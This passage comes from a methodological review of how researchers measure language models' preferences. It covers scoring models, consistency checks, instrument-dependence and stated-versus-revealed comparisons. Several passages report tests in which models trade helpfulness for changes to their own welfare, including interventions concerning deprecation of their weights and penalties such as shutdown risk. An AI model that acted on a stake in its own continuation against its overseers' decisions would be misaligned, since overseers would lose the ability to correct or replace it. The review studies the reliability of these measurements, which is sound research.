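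Kumar and colleagues fixed the score for doing neither task at zero, which gives the scale a more meaningful origin. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 2,272 comparisons per language model, with one score for each kind of beneficiary and separate terms for tedium and position. They had trained their copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents, each giving a different main reason why people use AI. All four sets lowered the scores for every kind of beneficiary. They could not have found this without the option to do neither task, because comparisons between tasks only determine the differences between scores.

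Even this zero is relative, because the scores would also fall if the training made declining more attractive. That change wouldn't affect the gaps between beneficiaries. After training on documents in which most users exploit others, the gap between work for a user and work for a third party fell from 1.57 to 0.15, so the original odds of nearly 5 to 1 became about 1.2 to 1.

The size of the gaps between scores also needs careful interpretation. When a model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice, which doubles every Bradley-Terry score but doesn't change the ranking. Large gaps can therefore mean that a model has strong preferences or that it answers with little randomness. In a Thurstonian model, the unit of the scores is arbitrary, because doubling all the means and standard deviations changes no prediction. Mazeika and colleagues found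 that fitted means from different temperatures correlated above 0.99 in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This shows that the relative spacing of the options changed little, but not that the gaps stayed the same size.

### Options that always win

If a model picks the poem over the scam email 10 times out of 10, the estimated odds are 10 to 0, and their logarithm is infinite. Raising the poem's score always makes the observed choices slightly more probable, so no finite score fits best. This happens often with harmful tasks, which may lose every comparison with a harmless one.

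The standard remedy is regularisation, which makes extreme scores costly. Instead of looking only for the scores that make the choices most probable, the computer maximises

(log-probability of the observed choices) − λ Σ β_i²

where λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls scores towards zero. Wang and colleagues used a penalty of this kind with λ = 0.1. If the poem and the scam email were the only two options, that penalty would turn 10 wins out of 10 into estimated odds of about 29 to 1. A single win out of 1 would give about 5 to 1, and 100 out of 100 about 190 to 1. The penalty dominates when there are few answers and loses its influence as they accumulate, which is reasonable, since one win is weak evidence of a strong preference.

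Adding invented observations has much the same effect. In their experiment on short and long versions of a job, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for how the chance of picking the shorter version changes with its length. Some models picked the same version every time, so the researchers added pairs of invented answers, one win and one loss, at the shortest and longest lengths. Adding one win and one loss to ten straight wins makes the odds 11 to 1.

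These methods turn the same ten wins into odds of 29 to 1 and 11 to 1, and neither figure comes from the model's behaviour alone. The researcher's settings usually have little effect on the order of the tasks, but they largely determine the exact gap between a task that always loses and the rest of the pool. This matters for any later analysis that uses the size of the scores, such as a Pearson correlation or a regression, because a few extreme scores can strongly influence the result.

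### Testing the fit on new pairs

A scoring model with enough free parameters can match the choices it was fitted to even if they follow no real order. The usual test is to leave some pairs out of the fit and see whether the scores predict the choices on those pairs. In the example, one would fit scores for the poem, the sorting job and the scam email using only the first two comparisons, then check whether the language model picks the poem over the scam email. Held-out accuracy is the share of left-out pairs in which the language model picks the higher-scoring option.

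Mazeika and colleagues found that this accuracy rose with the size of the language model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of Thurstonian model to the choices of seven language models in each of four domains, for a total of 28 fits. Three domains concerned numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth concerned political policies. Mean held-out accuracy was 94.4%, and individual fits ranged from 88.9% to 100%. All 28 passed the 85% threshold that Zhou and Ackerman had set before using the scores in a further experiment. In that experiment, offering models the outcomes they ranked highly did not improve their written work.

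Accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test. A random sample from a varied pool contains many lopsided pairs, such as a poem against a scam email, which even rough scores predict correctly. A test of close pairs is much harder. Accuracy also depends on whether predictions are compared with single answers or with the majority of many answers. If a model picks the poem 75% of the time, the best possible prediction is to choose the poem every time, which matches only 75% of single answers but always matches the majority.

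Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a correct prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. A stricter measure is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability, calculated from the scores, of the choice the model made. A wrong prediction adds 4.6 to the total if it was made with 99% confidence, but 0.7 if it was made with 51%. Researchers who want to use the size of the scores, and not just their order, should report a measure like this alongside accuracy.

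Accurate predictions don't show what the model is ranking the options by. Suppose a model favours whichever task needs the shorter reply, and the log-odds of its choices are proportional to the difference in length. Bradley-Terry then fits perfectly, and each task's score is its reply length multiplied by a negative constant. Held-out accuracy would be high, but it would also be high for a model that ranked tasks by a finely graded level of harm.

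Something similar could have happened in Zhou and Ackerman's three domains about lives, where each option names both a group and a number. A model that always chose to save more lives would make very predictable choices even if it had no view about religions or countries. This can't fully explain the good fits, because the policies had no such numbers and accuracy there still averaged 92.1%.

Preference scores can predict single answers with only modest accuracy even when one feature explains all of a model's preferences. For example, a model might choose between pairs drawn from 100 tasks, half of them harmful, always picking a harmless task over a harmful one and otherwise choosing at random. Two scores, one for all the harmless tasks and one for all the harmful ones, reproduce its choice probabilities exactly. They predict only about 75% of single answers, because nearly half the pairs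 contain two tasks of the same kind. To tell that harmfulness was the whole explanation, a researcher would need separate information about each task as well as the scores, such as a rating of how harmful it is or a count of the words it needs.

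## How consistent the measured preferences are

If a model prefers writing a poem to doing a sorting task, it should pick the poem when asked again, when the two tasks swap places, and when the question is reworded. Researchers measure this consistency in several ways. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another because each changes something different about the question.

### Repeating, rewording and reordering

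Repeat agreement is the chance that a model gives the same answer twice to an identical prompt. If it picks the poem with probability p, that chance is

p² + (1 − p)²

which comes to 58% when p is 0.7 and 82% when p is 0.9. A model with a slight preference will therefore often contradict itself, even if the preference is perfectly stable. At a temperature of 0, repeat agreement is close to 100% whatever the model prefers. The measure mostly shows how random the answers are.

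The flip rate is more demanding because it measures consistency across different versions of a question. In its welfare trade-off test on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked about each choice 30 times, with different wordings and option orders, and counted how often an answer disagreed with the model's majority answer. If 27 of the 30 answers favour one option, the flip rate for that choice is 10%. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 8%, and every model in the comparison was below 24%. A model that answered at random would score about 43%, because one of the two options usually gets more than 15 of the 30 answers by chance.

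An average flip rate depends heavily on which choices are included, since lopsided choices rarely flip. Neither flip rate nor held-out accuracy shows whether a model has a considered preference or is following a simple rule, such as always picking the longer option.

Changing only the order of the options can reverse many of a model's choices. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had four models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities included honesty, pride and a clear sense of what the model is, and each model saw all 496 pairs in both orders. Among pairs with a usable answer in both orders, swapping the options changed which quality the model chose 18.8% of the time for GPT-5.6 Terra, 19.8% for Gemma 4 31B, 43.8% for Qwen 3.8 27B and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

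These figures look much worse than Anthropic's partly because they are calculated differently. A pair decided by order alone counts fully here but adds only 50% to Anthropic's flip rate, because half of the answers disagree with the other half. Calculated that way, Claude Sonnet 5's 46.2% would become about 23%. Yazan also switched off reasoning, which may increase position bias. On an index from 0 (position makes no difference) to 1 (the model always takes the same slot), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.07. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's flips therefore probably come from position bias, and most of GPT-5.6 Terra's from pairs where it only weakly prefers one option.

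### When a new framing moves every answer

Choices also shifted substantially between framings in the Anthropic test that produced the 8% flip rate. Under the neutral wording, Claude Mythos Preview chose, 59% of the time, a change to its own circumstances over saving a user a few hours. The rate was much higher when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team or included the note about how training may affect a model's view of its own welfare.

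The system card gives inconsistent figures for Claude Mythos Preview. It first gives 83% for the welfare-team wording, but later gives 91% for that wording and 83% for the one with the note about training. The later passage probably swaps the two figures. For the neutral, welfare-team and training-note wordings, the card lists 47%, 80% and 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 40%, 45% and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its earlier passage gives the same 80% and 45% for the welfare-team wording. For the three wordings in the same order, Claude Mythos Preview's figures should be 59%, 83% and 91%. On either reading, mentioning the welfare team raised that model's rate by at least 24 percentage points.

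A shift of that size is compatible with a flip rate of 8%. The 30 versions of each question appear to vary the wording within one framing, so if one version mentions the welfare team, they all do. The mention shifts the individual answers and the majority answer together, so very few answers differ from the majority. Flip rates therefore can't measure an influence that every version of a question shares.

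The three models ranked in the same order under every framing, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than the percentages themselves. Anthropic makes such comparisons in later system cards. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was more willing than earlier models to give up helpfulness for changes aimed at its welfare, and that Claude Mythos 5 put somewhat more weight on helpfulness than its predecessors did.

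Yazan tested the effect of framing by changing three things about the question: whether improving one quality makes the other worse, whether the update is for the model or for another AI assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose. Across 32 qualities, four models and three changes, 26 of 384 shifts in win rate were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Yazan concludes that the ranking is largely stable, but the test supports this only weakly, because each win rate comes from only 31 pairs and only large shifts remain significant after the correction. Correlating the full rankings under different framings would measure stability more directly.

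Sixteen of the 26 shifts came from changing who receives the update. For example, Gemma 4 31B's win rate for "satisfaction with what it is" rose from 8.1% to 41.9% when the update was for another assistant. This needn't be an inconsistency, since someone can want different things for themselves and for others. A framing effect is evidence of instability only if both prompts measure the same preference.

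The reply format can affect the measured preferences even when the question stays the same. The scores of the least popular tasks depend on very few answers if the model is allowed to refuse in free text, and on answers that may be close to arbitrary if the software accepts only "A" or "B".

### Three-way cycles

Flip rates are computed one pair at a time, so they don't measure whether choices across pairs are consistent with a single ranking. Suppose a model picks the poem over the summary and the summary over the sorting job, but the sorting job over the poem. No ranking can reproduce these choices, even if the model repeats each one every time. This is a three-way cycle, the pattern that let a dealer drain the stamp collector's money. The cycle rate is the share of triples, usually sampled at random, that form such a cycle.

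Three pairs can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, so a model that answers at random has a cycle rate of 25%. A model with orderly preferences can also produce cycles if its answers are somewhat random. Suppose it picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 90% of the time, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for equally spaced scores. With one answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is

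0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 11%

If the score gaps double, the ranking stays the same, but the three probabilities become 90%, 90% and 98.8%, and the chance of a cycle falls to about 2%. A low cycle rate can therefore reflect a decisive model and options that are far apart, as well as transitive preferences.

The effect of position bias on cycles depends on how the researcher orders the options. If a model always picks the first option and the order is randomised, its answers are effectively random and a quarter of the triples will be cycles. If the options are always listed alphabetically, the same model will appear to rank them in alphabetical order and will produce no cycles.

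### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from their 500 descriptions of events and found that cycles were much rarer in larger models. The rate was below 1% for the largest of their 23 models. More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, also chose more confidently on average. Greater confidence lowers the cycle rate by itself, as the example above shows, so the two trends are not independent evidence that larger models have better-ordered preferences.

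Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose. Their design compared only questions with the same number, which gives 120 triples in each group of ten questions and 2,400 in all. Cycles became rarer as a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, went up (r = −0.67). They also measured preference strength as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from an even split:

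S = mean of |P(i over j) − 0.5|

Preference strength rose with capability on both the Quora questions (r = 0.51) and the work assignments (r = 0.55). These results extend Mazeika and colleagues' finding from reports about states of the world to choices a model has to act on.

The result for cycles is less certain than the result for strength, because Wang and colleagues removed position bias from strength but not from cycles. Several of the weaker models had severe position biases, which would give them many cycles whatever they preferred. When Wang and colleagues left out every model that would favour one position at least 76% of the time when two options scored equally, the correlation on the Quora questions was still −0.60, though the rank correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer significant. On the work assignments, the correlation shrank to −0.25. With only 13 models left, that result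 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35, so it neither confirms nor rules out a trend.

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, since intransitive choices are incoherent whether position bias or something else causes them. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave. Someone who asks a model to choose between two suppliers will get poor advice if it always favours the first one listed. But the claim that more capable models rank tasks in a more orderly way should be tested on the filtered figures, because a weaker model might have an orderly ranking that its position bias hides. The filtered figures support the claim reasonably well for questions but are inconclusive for work assignments.

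### Splitting the answers in half

Reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that isn't measurement error, applies to the whole set of scores at once. To estimate split-half reliability, a researcher divides the answers into two halves, fits a separate set of scores to each, and correlates the two sets. Each half has only half of the data, so this correlation, r, is lower than the reliability of scores fitted to everything. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

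reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full scores have an estimated reliability of 0.75.

How the researcher splits the answers determines what counts as error. If each half contains repeated answers to the same prompts, only randomness in the replies counts. If the halves contain different pairs, the effect of which tasks each task happened to be compared with counts as well, and if they use different wordings, so do the effects of wording. But if every prompt asks the model to choose between two descriptions, splitting the answers can't show whether a rating scale or a request for a price would have produced similar scores. To test that, the researcher has to measure the same preferences with another method and correlate the two sets of scores, although noise in either set lowers the correlation.

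### The same outcomes through five instruments

Published studies disagree about how coherent models' preferences are, but they also use different models, options and instruments, so it was unclear which difference was responsible. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and options fixed and changed only the instrument. The options were 15 outcomes relevant to model welfare, such as shutdown, repetitive work, losing memory between conversations and human oversight. Hung tested eight models on each outcome with five instruments, five times each, and collected 11,400 answers.

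One of the five instruments was the forced-choice prompt that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Another asked the model to predict a choice it was about to make. Two were intensity ramps, in which the model plays for points but one option carries a penalty, such as a risk of shutdown, and the score is the level of penalty at which the model stops taking the points. One ramp described the penalty in numbers and the other in words. The last instrument asked the model directly at what rate it would trade one outcome for another. Hung had also planned a behavioural task but didn't build it, so none of the five made a model carry out what it chose.

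Instruments of the same type agreed closely. When scores were averaged over the models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, so they are nearly one instrument, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one. These last two figures are imprecise because there are only 15 outcomes, and a correlation of 0.01 would fit a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Still, they are clearly much lower than the correlations within each type.

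Hung can't rule out that a scoring error caused the negative correlation. The verbal ramp needed new text for its favourable outcomes, and the direction of that text could be wrong. It seems unlikely that the whole ramp is reversed, because its scores would then run opposite to those of the numerical ramp.

The instruments may also give different results because they measure different things. A forced choice measures which of two situations the model prefers. A ramp measures how much of one bad thing the model will accept in exchange for points it has been told to collect, so the result also depends on how closely the model follows that instruction and on how the researcher set the levels of the bad thing. For four of the 15 outcomes, the ramp varied a probability, a delay, a duration or a number of items instead of an intensity, and it isn't obvious how steps on these different scales compare.

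### How much of the signal belongs to the model

Hung used generalisability theory, a method from psychological testing, to divide the variance in the scores among the conditions that produced them. The five instruments use different units, so Hung first standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument. This gave the following breakdown of the variance.

| Source of variance | What it captures | Share of total |
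|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Models and instruments agree that an outcome ranks high or low | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | A model differs from the others in the same way on every instrument | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for every model | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | A model differs from the others in a way that changes with the instrument | 18.6% |
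| Residual | Repeats of the same measurement differ | 31.1% |

The main result compares two of these sources, the differences between models that persist across instruments and the differences that change with the instrument. Their variances are 0.0279 and 0.1963, so the share that depends on the instrument is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 87.6%

This share wouldn't be zero even if the instruments had no effect, because some are more precise than others. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had the same preferences across all five instruments. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes whose ramps didn't vary intensity.

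The figure covers five of the eight models because the analysis needs a score in every cell. Hermes 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B, often hit the reply-length limit, and Llama 3.1 70B also dropped out. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, which leaves no ranking to analyse. The exchange-rate instrument produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the verbal ramp, so the type of question affects whether a model gives a usable answer as well as what it answers.

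Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the analysis even though 96% of its exchange-rate answers were also zero. Standardising such scores magnifies the few nonzero answers until the scores vary as much as a full ranking would, which could exaggerate the effect of the instrument. The share stayed high when Hung removed either Gemini or the exchange-rate instrument, so this distortion can't account for most of it. Still, this was a single author's project from a short research sprint, and it is worth replicating with the missing models.

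### The generalisability coefficient

The generalisability coefficient is a form of reliability that counts the choice of instrument as a source of error. It estimates what proportion of the variance in the measured scores would reappear with a new set of instruments and new repeats. With n instruments and k repeats on each, Hung's coefficient is

G = V_mo / (V_mo + V_mio / n + V_e / (n × k))

where V_mo is the variance of the differences between models that persist across instruments, V_mio the variance of those that change with the instrument, and V_e the residual variance. For five instruments and five repeats,

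G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) ≈ 0.348

With one instrument and one repeat, G is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279), or about 0.051. Hung describes this as the design that published studies use, though many of them collect repeated answers. But repetition doesn't help much. Unlimited repeats of a single instrument would eliminate V_e, but would raise G to only 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or about 0.12. In Hung's own design, doubling the repeats raises G from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516.

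Psychologists conventionally ask for a reliability of 0.80 before they use a test to decide about an individual. For G to reach 0.80, the error terms must add up to a quarter of V_mo, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, a single instrument contributes an error of 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 ≈ 0.262, so the number of instruments needed is

n = 0.262 / 0.0070 ≈ 37.5

or 38 in practice. This is a rough number. The published variances imply a standard error of about 0.016 on V_mo, and moving V_mo by that much in either direction gives anything from 24 to 88 instruments. The projection also assumes that new instruments would disagree with one another about as much as these five do. Thirty-eight paraphrases of a forced-choice prompt would agree far better, but they would only test forced choice.

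The formula for the coefficient covers only the part of a model's ranking that differs from other models' rankings, although Hung writes that the coefficient describes how well the model's ranking of the outcomes generalises. The formula leaves out the preferences that all the models share, which account for 17.9% of the variance. This omission matters because the five models in the analysis had quite similar rankings, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. If the aim is to learn how one model ranks the outcomes, shared preferences should count as signal, and the effects that an instrument has on every model should count as error. Hung doesn't report a coefficient calculated this way, but the same variances give about 0.65 for five instruments with five repeats, and about 0.21 for one instrument with one repeat. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 instruments instead of 38.

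So a single instrument does not reliably show how a model ranks these outcomes, and it is even less reliable for showing how that model differs from others. The second problem is more serious for system cards, which often compare a new model's preferences with those of its predecessors.

### Repeatable answers and preferences that survive

The average doesn't show how much the results differ between outcomes. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for accepting criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for weight deletion, compute reduction, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing interaction. A zero doesn't mean that the models are indifferent, because if they all disliked an outcome equally, there would be no differences between them to measure. For weight deletion, however, the models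 differed considerably on individual instruments, and those differences changed more from one instrument to the next than for any other outcome.

In Anthropic's trade-off test, Claude Mythos Preview was 55 percentage points more likely than earlier models to choose an intervention concerning the deprecation of its weights. The flip rate was 8%, so this difference would probably appear again if Anthropic repeated its questions. Hung's results give reason to doubt that it would appear on a ramp or in exchange rates, although Hung's final analysis included no Claude model and deprecating weights is not the same as deleting them. Anthropic has measured a repeatable answer to one type of question, but one would want to see the same result on another type of instrument before calling it a preference of the model's.

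How many measurement methods need to show the same preference depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A developer who wants to know which of two tasks a model will pick needs only answers that are stable in that format, and the agreement between most of Anthropic's task wordings suggests that they fairly often are. A company that bases its decision about preserving a model's weights on what the model wants is relying on a preference that shouldn't depend on the format of the question.

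Consistency across measurement methods doesn't show where a preference comes from, either. Developers train models to respond to human oversight in particular ways, and a model could express the attitude it was trained to have equally well as a choice, a threshold or a price. Differences between models on human oversight might then be stable because their developers trained them differently.

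## Comparing stated and revealed scores directly

The simplest way to compare a model's stated scores with those revealed by its choices is to calculate a single measure of how well they agree. In published studies, this measure ranges from clearly positive to slightly negative. Much of this variation comes from which questions the researchers asked and which answers they allowed.

### Shifts in answer probabilities

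Gu and colleagues measured how far a model's answers move between a general question and concrete scenarios. Let q be the probability that the model favours principle A when it gets only the general question, and p the share of scenarios in which it picks the option that fits A. The absolute deviation is |p − q|. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another:

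D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose a model favours saving the greater number in 80% of its general answers but in only 50% of the scenarios. With base-10 logarithms,

D = 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.097

If the model instead goes from 99% to 69%, the absolute deviation is again 0.30, but the divergence is 0.354. KL divergence rises steeply when the scenarios produce answers that the general question almost never produced. It also doesn't distinguish between scenarios that weaken the stated preference and those that strengthen it. A move from 60% to 90% scores 0.098, even though it strengthens the preference.

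Averaged over the 23 general questions, the absolute deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the KL divergence was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues conclude that context has a much stronger effect on GPT's underlying principles than on Gemini's. This doesn't follow, because both measures are calculated from the same two probabilities, and the KL divergence gives no more evidence about a model's internal reasoning than the absolute deviation does.

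The gap in KL divergence may be largely due to the handling of zeros. If a model gives the same answer to every paraphrase of the general question, its general probability is 0 or 1, and one contrary scenario makes the divergence infinite. Many of the published figures match base-10 logarithms with 0.001 added to each general probability, which caps the divergence at about 3. An answer that goes from 0% to two thirds scores 1.72 with this constant, but would score 1.06 with 0.01. Two of the 23 questions account for about a third of GPT-4.1's total. One Gemini entry also has an absolute deviation of 0.312 and a divergence of 0.000, which no two distributions can produce. The absolute deviations are easier to trust, and they show almost no difference between the models.

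The abstract attributes the shifts to minor changes in "prompt format", but most of the scenarios change the situation. In one, a colleague who contributed 5% less than others asks for equal bonuses, and GPT-4.1's explanation is that he wants to maximise his pay. When the model is the low contributor, its explanation is that performance is hard to measure. In another, the model picks the more attractive partner when it plays Peter and the one who earns more when it plays Kate. Only the names and genders differ between the two prompts, but the model's explanation for Kate's choice is compatibility, with no mention of gender. This comparison is better evidence of a gap between report and choice than the averages are, because one can see what changed the answer.

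The averages also depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. GPT-4.1 would swerve an autonomous car into one person to save five, but not into two people, so its choices fit the principle it endorsed in half of these two scenarios. If the researchers had added versions with three and four people, and the model had declined to swerve in both, the share would have fallen to a quarter without any change in the model.

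Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though they prompted it to choose.

### Sixteen values ranked twice

Chiu and colleagues compared rankings of the 16 values instead of probabilities. Their ranking method is called LitmusValues, and their set of dilemmas is called AIRiskDilemmas. The Spearman correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

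If we treat the sixteen values as a small sample of those that could have been tested, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.58 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and from about −0.70 to 0.21 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results rule out close agreement between stated and revealed scores, but they don't show that the models choose against their stated preferences.

One value accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Both models ranked Privacy 14th in the abstract questions and first in the dilemmas. With d as the difference between a value's two ranks, and n = 16, Spearman's formula is

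ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − Σd²/680

Privacy has d = 13, so it alone lowers ρ by 169/680, or about 0.25.

An unclear idea of what "privacy" means doesn't seem to be the reason, because the stated rankings barely changed when Chiu and colleagues added definitions to the abstract questions (correlations of 0.976 and 0.991 between the versions). But the abstract question doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake. Across ten models, Privacy ranked an average of 5.9 places higher when the dilemma affected a human than when it affected another AI system. A model could therefore rank Privacy low in general and still consistently protect people's personal data.

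The labels on the actions are another possible reason. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher with instructions to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it to human overseers, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The dilemma is labelled as a conflict between Care and Privacy, so a model that stayed silent only to follow its grading instructions would still get credit for Privacy. Human annotators rated how well the labelled values supported the actions in 150 of the dilemmas, averaging 4.25 out of 5, so the labels are mostly sensible. But neither these ratings nor a win–loss record can show whether a model chose an action because of those values.

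### Allowing a neutral answer

Both studies required a definite answer to every question. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the comparison of 16 values on 24 models and varied whether the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They calculated the Spearman correlation under three conditions.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
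| May be neutral | Must choose | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May be neutral | May be neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models often answered neutrally. On the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, so even the most decisive model picked a value in only about half of the comparisons. Models differed more on the dilemmas. The Llama models mostly picked an action, but versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model answered nearly every dilemma neutrally. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings and excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

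This helps explain why the correlation collapses in the third condition. The revealed ranking normally draws on 3,000 dilemmas, but a model that is neutral on 95% of them leaves only 150 choices for ranking 16 values. With so few choices, one would expect noise to bring the correlation near zero, even if those choices agree with what the model reports.

Researchers who want to predict behaviour have a reason to force a choice in the dilemmas but not in the abstract questions. An AI system writing an oversight report has to mention the deception or leave it out, and "depends" isn't an available action. It could ask a human what to do, but that is a third action with its own consequences, and a neutral answer doesn't show that the model would take it.

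### Truer preferences or easier pairs

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to the removal of weak signals. On this view, a model with no real preference between privacy and wisdom answers arbitrarily when it has to choose, and many such answers distort the stated ranking. With a neutral option, the model can give definite answers only for pairs on which it has a preference.

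The rise could also come from keeping the pairs that are easiest to answer. If a model picks a value only when the answer seems obvious, as with truthfulness against creativity, its stated ranking will separate the ethical values from the rest but contain little information about the order within each group. The correlation can still be high. If two rankings of 16 values agree only on which eight belong in the top half, and the order within each half is random, ρ averages 0.75.

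Agreement on just a few values can also produce a substantial correlation. Chiu and colleagues found that creativity, adaptability and learning were consistently among the lowest-ranked values in the dilemmas for leading models. If a model's stated ranking also put those three at the bottom but was otherwise random, ρ would average about 0.46. We can't tell from the published correlation of 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B how much of it comes from a broad division like this.

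Excluding neutral answers also distorts the stated ranking, because the ranking is based on win rates and the values are no longer all compared with the same set of values. If a model picks privacy over creativity but gives neutral answers when privacy is paired with any other value, privacy has a win rate of 100%. Even a Bradley-Terry score would be very uncertain with only one comparison.

The question wording may also have changed between conditions. Mahajan and colleagues describe their forced-choice condition as a reproduction of the earlier method, whose questions include "do you lean toward" one value or the other. Their neutral-option questions ask which value should generally take priority when the two conflict. If the forced-choice condition used the original questions, some of the rise could come from the change in wording.

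The researchers could settle most of this with answers they already have. They could recalculate ρ from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the model later gave a definite answer. If ρ rises to about 0.7, dropping the other pairs explains the improvement. If it stays near 0.2, the new questions or options changed the answers. The dilemmas could also show what the neutral answers mean. If the model chooses each of two values it called equal about half the time, its neutral answer was accurate. If it nearly always chooses the same one, it has a preference it didn't report.

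Until someone does this, the result supports only the conditional claim that when a model is willing to rank two values in the abstract, its choices in dilemmas tend to agree with that ranking. A developer can still learn from this that a definite answer is more informative than a forced one, and that the model's report gives no prediction for at least half of the comparisons.

Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable models had higher correlations in the second condition (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02). The Pearson correlation was 0.42 and not significant, and neither of the other conditions showed a trend. The pattern may be real, but only one of the six results was significant, so the evidence for it is weak.

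### Telling the model to follow its own ranking

If a model's choices don't follow its stated ranking of values, a developer might try putting that ranking into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Mahajan and colleagues did this with each model's own ranking and included a definition of each value. They instructed the model to find the highest-ranked value on each side of a dilemma, then take the action supported by the higher-ranked of the two.

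The instructions rarely helped. They raised the correlation modestly for Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B but lowered it for many other models, including every Claude model.

Even a perfectly obedient model would not get a correlation of 1 on this test. The prompt's instruction is to decide by the highest-ranked value alone, but the scoring gives a win to every value behind the chosen action. If adaptability often appears on the same side as truthfulness, a model that always follows truthfulness will also produce wins for adaptability. The tested model may also identify different values in a dilemma than the model that labelled it did. A fairer test would compare the actual correlation with the one a perfectly obedient model would get.

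Other work has had more success with prompts. Liu (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, reports that detailed value orderings improved alignment with a target ranking by 14%. Mahajan and colleagues describe Liu's gain as about 23% with three values and only about 4% with six, so longer lists may be harder for models to follow. Very short lists, however, are a poor test. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects that a ranking of two or three values leaves little to compare, and with three values, Spearman's ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

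### Reported interests and visits to rooms

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they wanted to talk about with what they did in a virtual environment. They first asked three Claude models open questions about what they would like to discuss, using three wordings 100 times each. The topics depended partly on the wording. Claude Opus 4 mentioned consciousness 74 times when asked what it would most like to discuss, but its most frequent keywords were "liminal" and "spaces" when it was told to talk about anything it liked.

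They then built four rooms with 20 letters each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour with a preview of every letter, the model could move between rooms and read what it liked. If it had no preference, about 25% of the letters it read would come from the room with its favourite topics. The figures below are averages over ten sessions per condition.

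| Model | Free exploration | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

When no coins were involved, the two newer models clearly spent more of their reading on the topics they had named. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about equally in every room. Tagliabue and Dung interpret the overall pattern as notable agreement between reports and behaviour, though it was stronger in some models and conditions than in others.

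The design doesn't show whether the reported interests mattered. Philosophical conversation might attract any model more than repetitive tasks or insults do, whatever topics it had named beforehand. Adding a fifth room with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's favourite topics would help test this. If Opus 4 read as much there as in the room with its own topics, its reported interests would explain little beyond what a general liking for open-ended conversation already explains.

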